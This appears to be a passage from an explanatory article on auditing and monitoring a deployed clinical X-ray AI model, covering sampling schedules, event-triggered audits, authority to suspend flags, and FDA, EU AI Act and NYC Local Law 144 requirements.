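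The correction keeps the result valid even if the second model is biased, but an inaccurate second model saves little work. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies the approach to continuous monitoring. Its method raises an alarm when the error rate has risen by more than a set tolerance, and it limits the chance of a false alarm.

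### A workable schedule

The hospital should first record enough to reconstruct each decision. The PACS-AI platform logs the model's inputs and outputs, the time, the model version and how the clinician responded. For a shortcut audit, the hospital should add the scanner, the site, any visible tags, the threshold in use, and when and how it confirmed the diagnosis. A clinician's agreement with the model is useful feedback but shouldn't count as a confirmed diagnosis, because the clinician may have just followed the model's flag.

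Flagged patients already receive a second scan, so most additional checks should go to unflagged ones. A reasonable monthly minimum would be 20 patients chosen at random, 20 about whom the model was uncertain, and 20 from any new scanner or small clinic. The random sample can reveal a general failure, while the other two make it easier to find a local one. To combine the three samples into one estimate, the hospital must record each patient's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

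The hospital should also keep a fixed set of X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. Rerunning the model on this set after a software update shows whether the update has changed its predictions. A fixed set can't show whether the patients have changed, so *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends combining it with expert review of recent cases.

Many harmful changes are easier to learn about from colleagues than from statistics. The radiology department knows that a new scanner is coming before the scanner produces its first image. The hospital can therefore decide in advance which events require a new audit:

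| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New scanner, site or tagging policy | Repeat the swap test on images from the new conditions, then confirm diagnoses for at least the first 20 patients |
| New model version or threshold | Run the fixed set again and repeat the audit by tag and diagnosis |
| New definition of the disease | Update the diagnoses in the fixed set before comparing results |
| Alarm without outcomes | Confirm diagnoses for a random sample of current patients |
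| Alarm based on outcomes | Stop showing flags for the affected patients while someone investigates |

Someone must have the authority to carry out the last response without waiting for the developer's approval. This could be the head of radiology, with a deputy for nights and weekends. The hospital should also decide how doctors will work without the flags. If they can read the X-rays themselves for a few days, a false alarm creates some extra work, while a delayed response to a real problem could mean more missed patients.

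Automatically retraining the model on new data isn't a safe alternative. Dolin and colleagues point out that retraining still needs confirmed outcomes, can respond to random fluctuations, and makes it harder to tell which version caused an error. Each retrained model would also need its own audit.

### Legal duties to audit and monitor

The US FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers AI devices throughout their use. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the draft recommends that manufacturers generally have a plan to monitor performance after release. The draft is marked as nonbinding and not for implementation. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its B-list, for documents the agency would publish only if it had the resources. *FDA to prioritize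 guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 also include guidance on AI.

The FDA is considering separate rules for devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that covers monitoring after release, including changes to an underlying model that another company may control. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper isn't guidance or policy and that comments are open until 19 October.

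Harm reports submitted to the FDA cannot adequately replace monitoring. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports about AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found missing, vague and inaccurate information. The reports also did not cover whether a model's training data represented its patients. Reports of individual incidents are especially unlikely to reveal a shortcut, since each missed patient may look like an ordinary mistake.

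The EU's AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, under a written plan. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to monitor it, and to suspend its use and inform the provider if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The Act doesn't require performance to be tested separately for each combination of attribute and label, so a provider could monitor average accuracy for years without checking the cases where the two don't pair as they usually do in the training data.

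Under New York City's bias-audit law, Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share selected in each group, with groups defined by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest share to get that group's impact ratio.

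If a tool selects 20% of women and 25% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.8, whether it selected the best applicants or the worst. The ratio doesn't measure the tool's errors, because it doesn't compare the tool's choices with how well applicants could do the job. For the X-ray model, the ratio would be 1 for both sexes before and after the tag stopped working, because the model flags half of each sex throughout.
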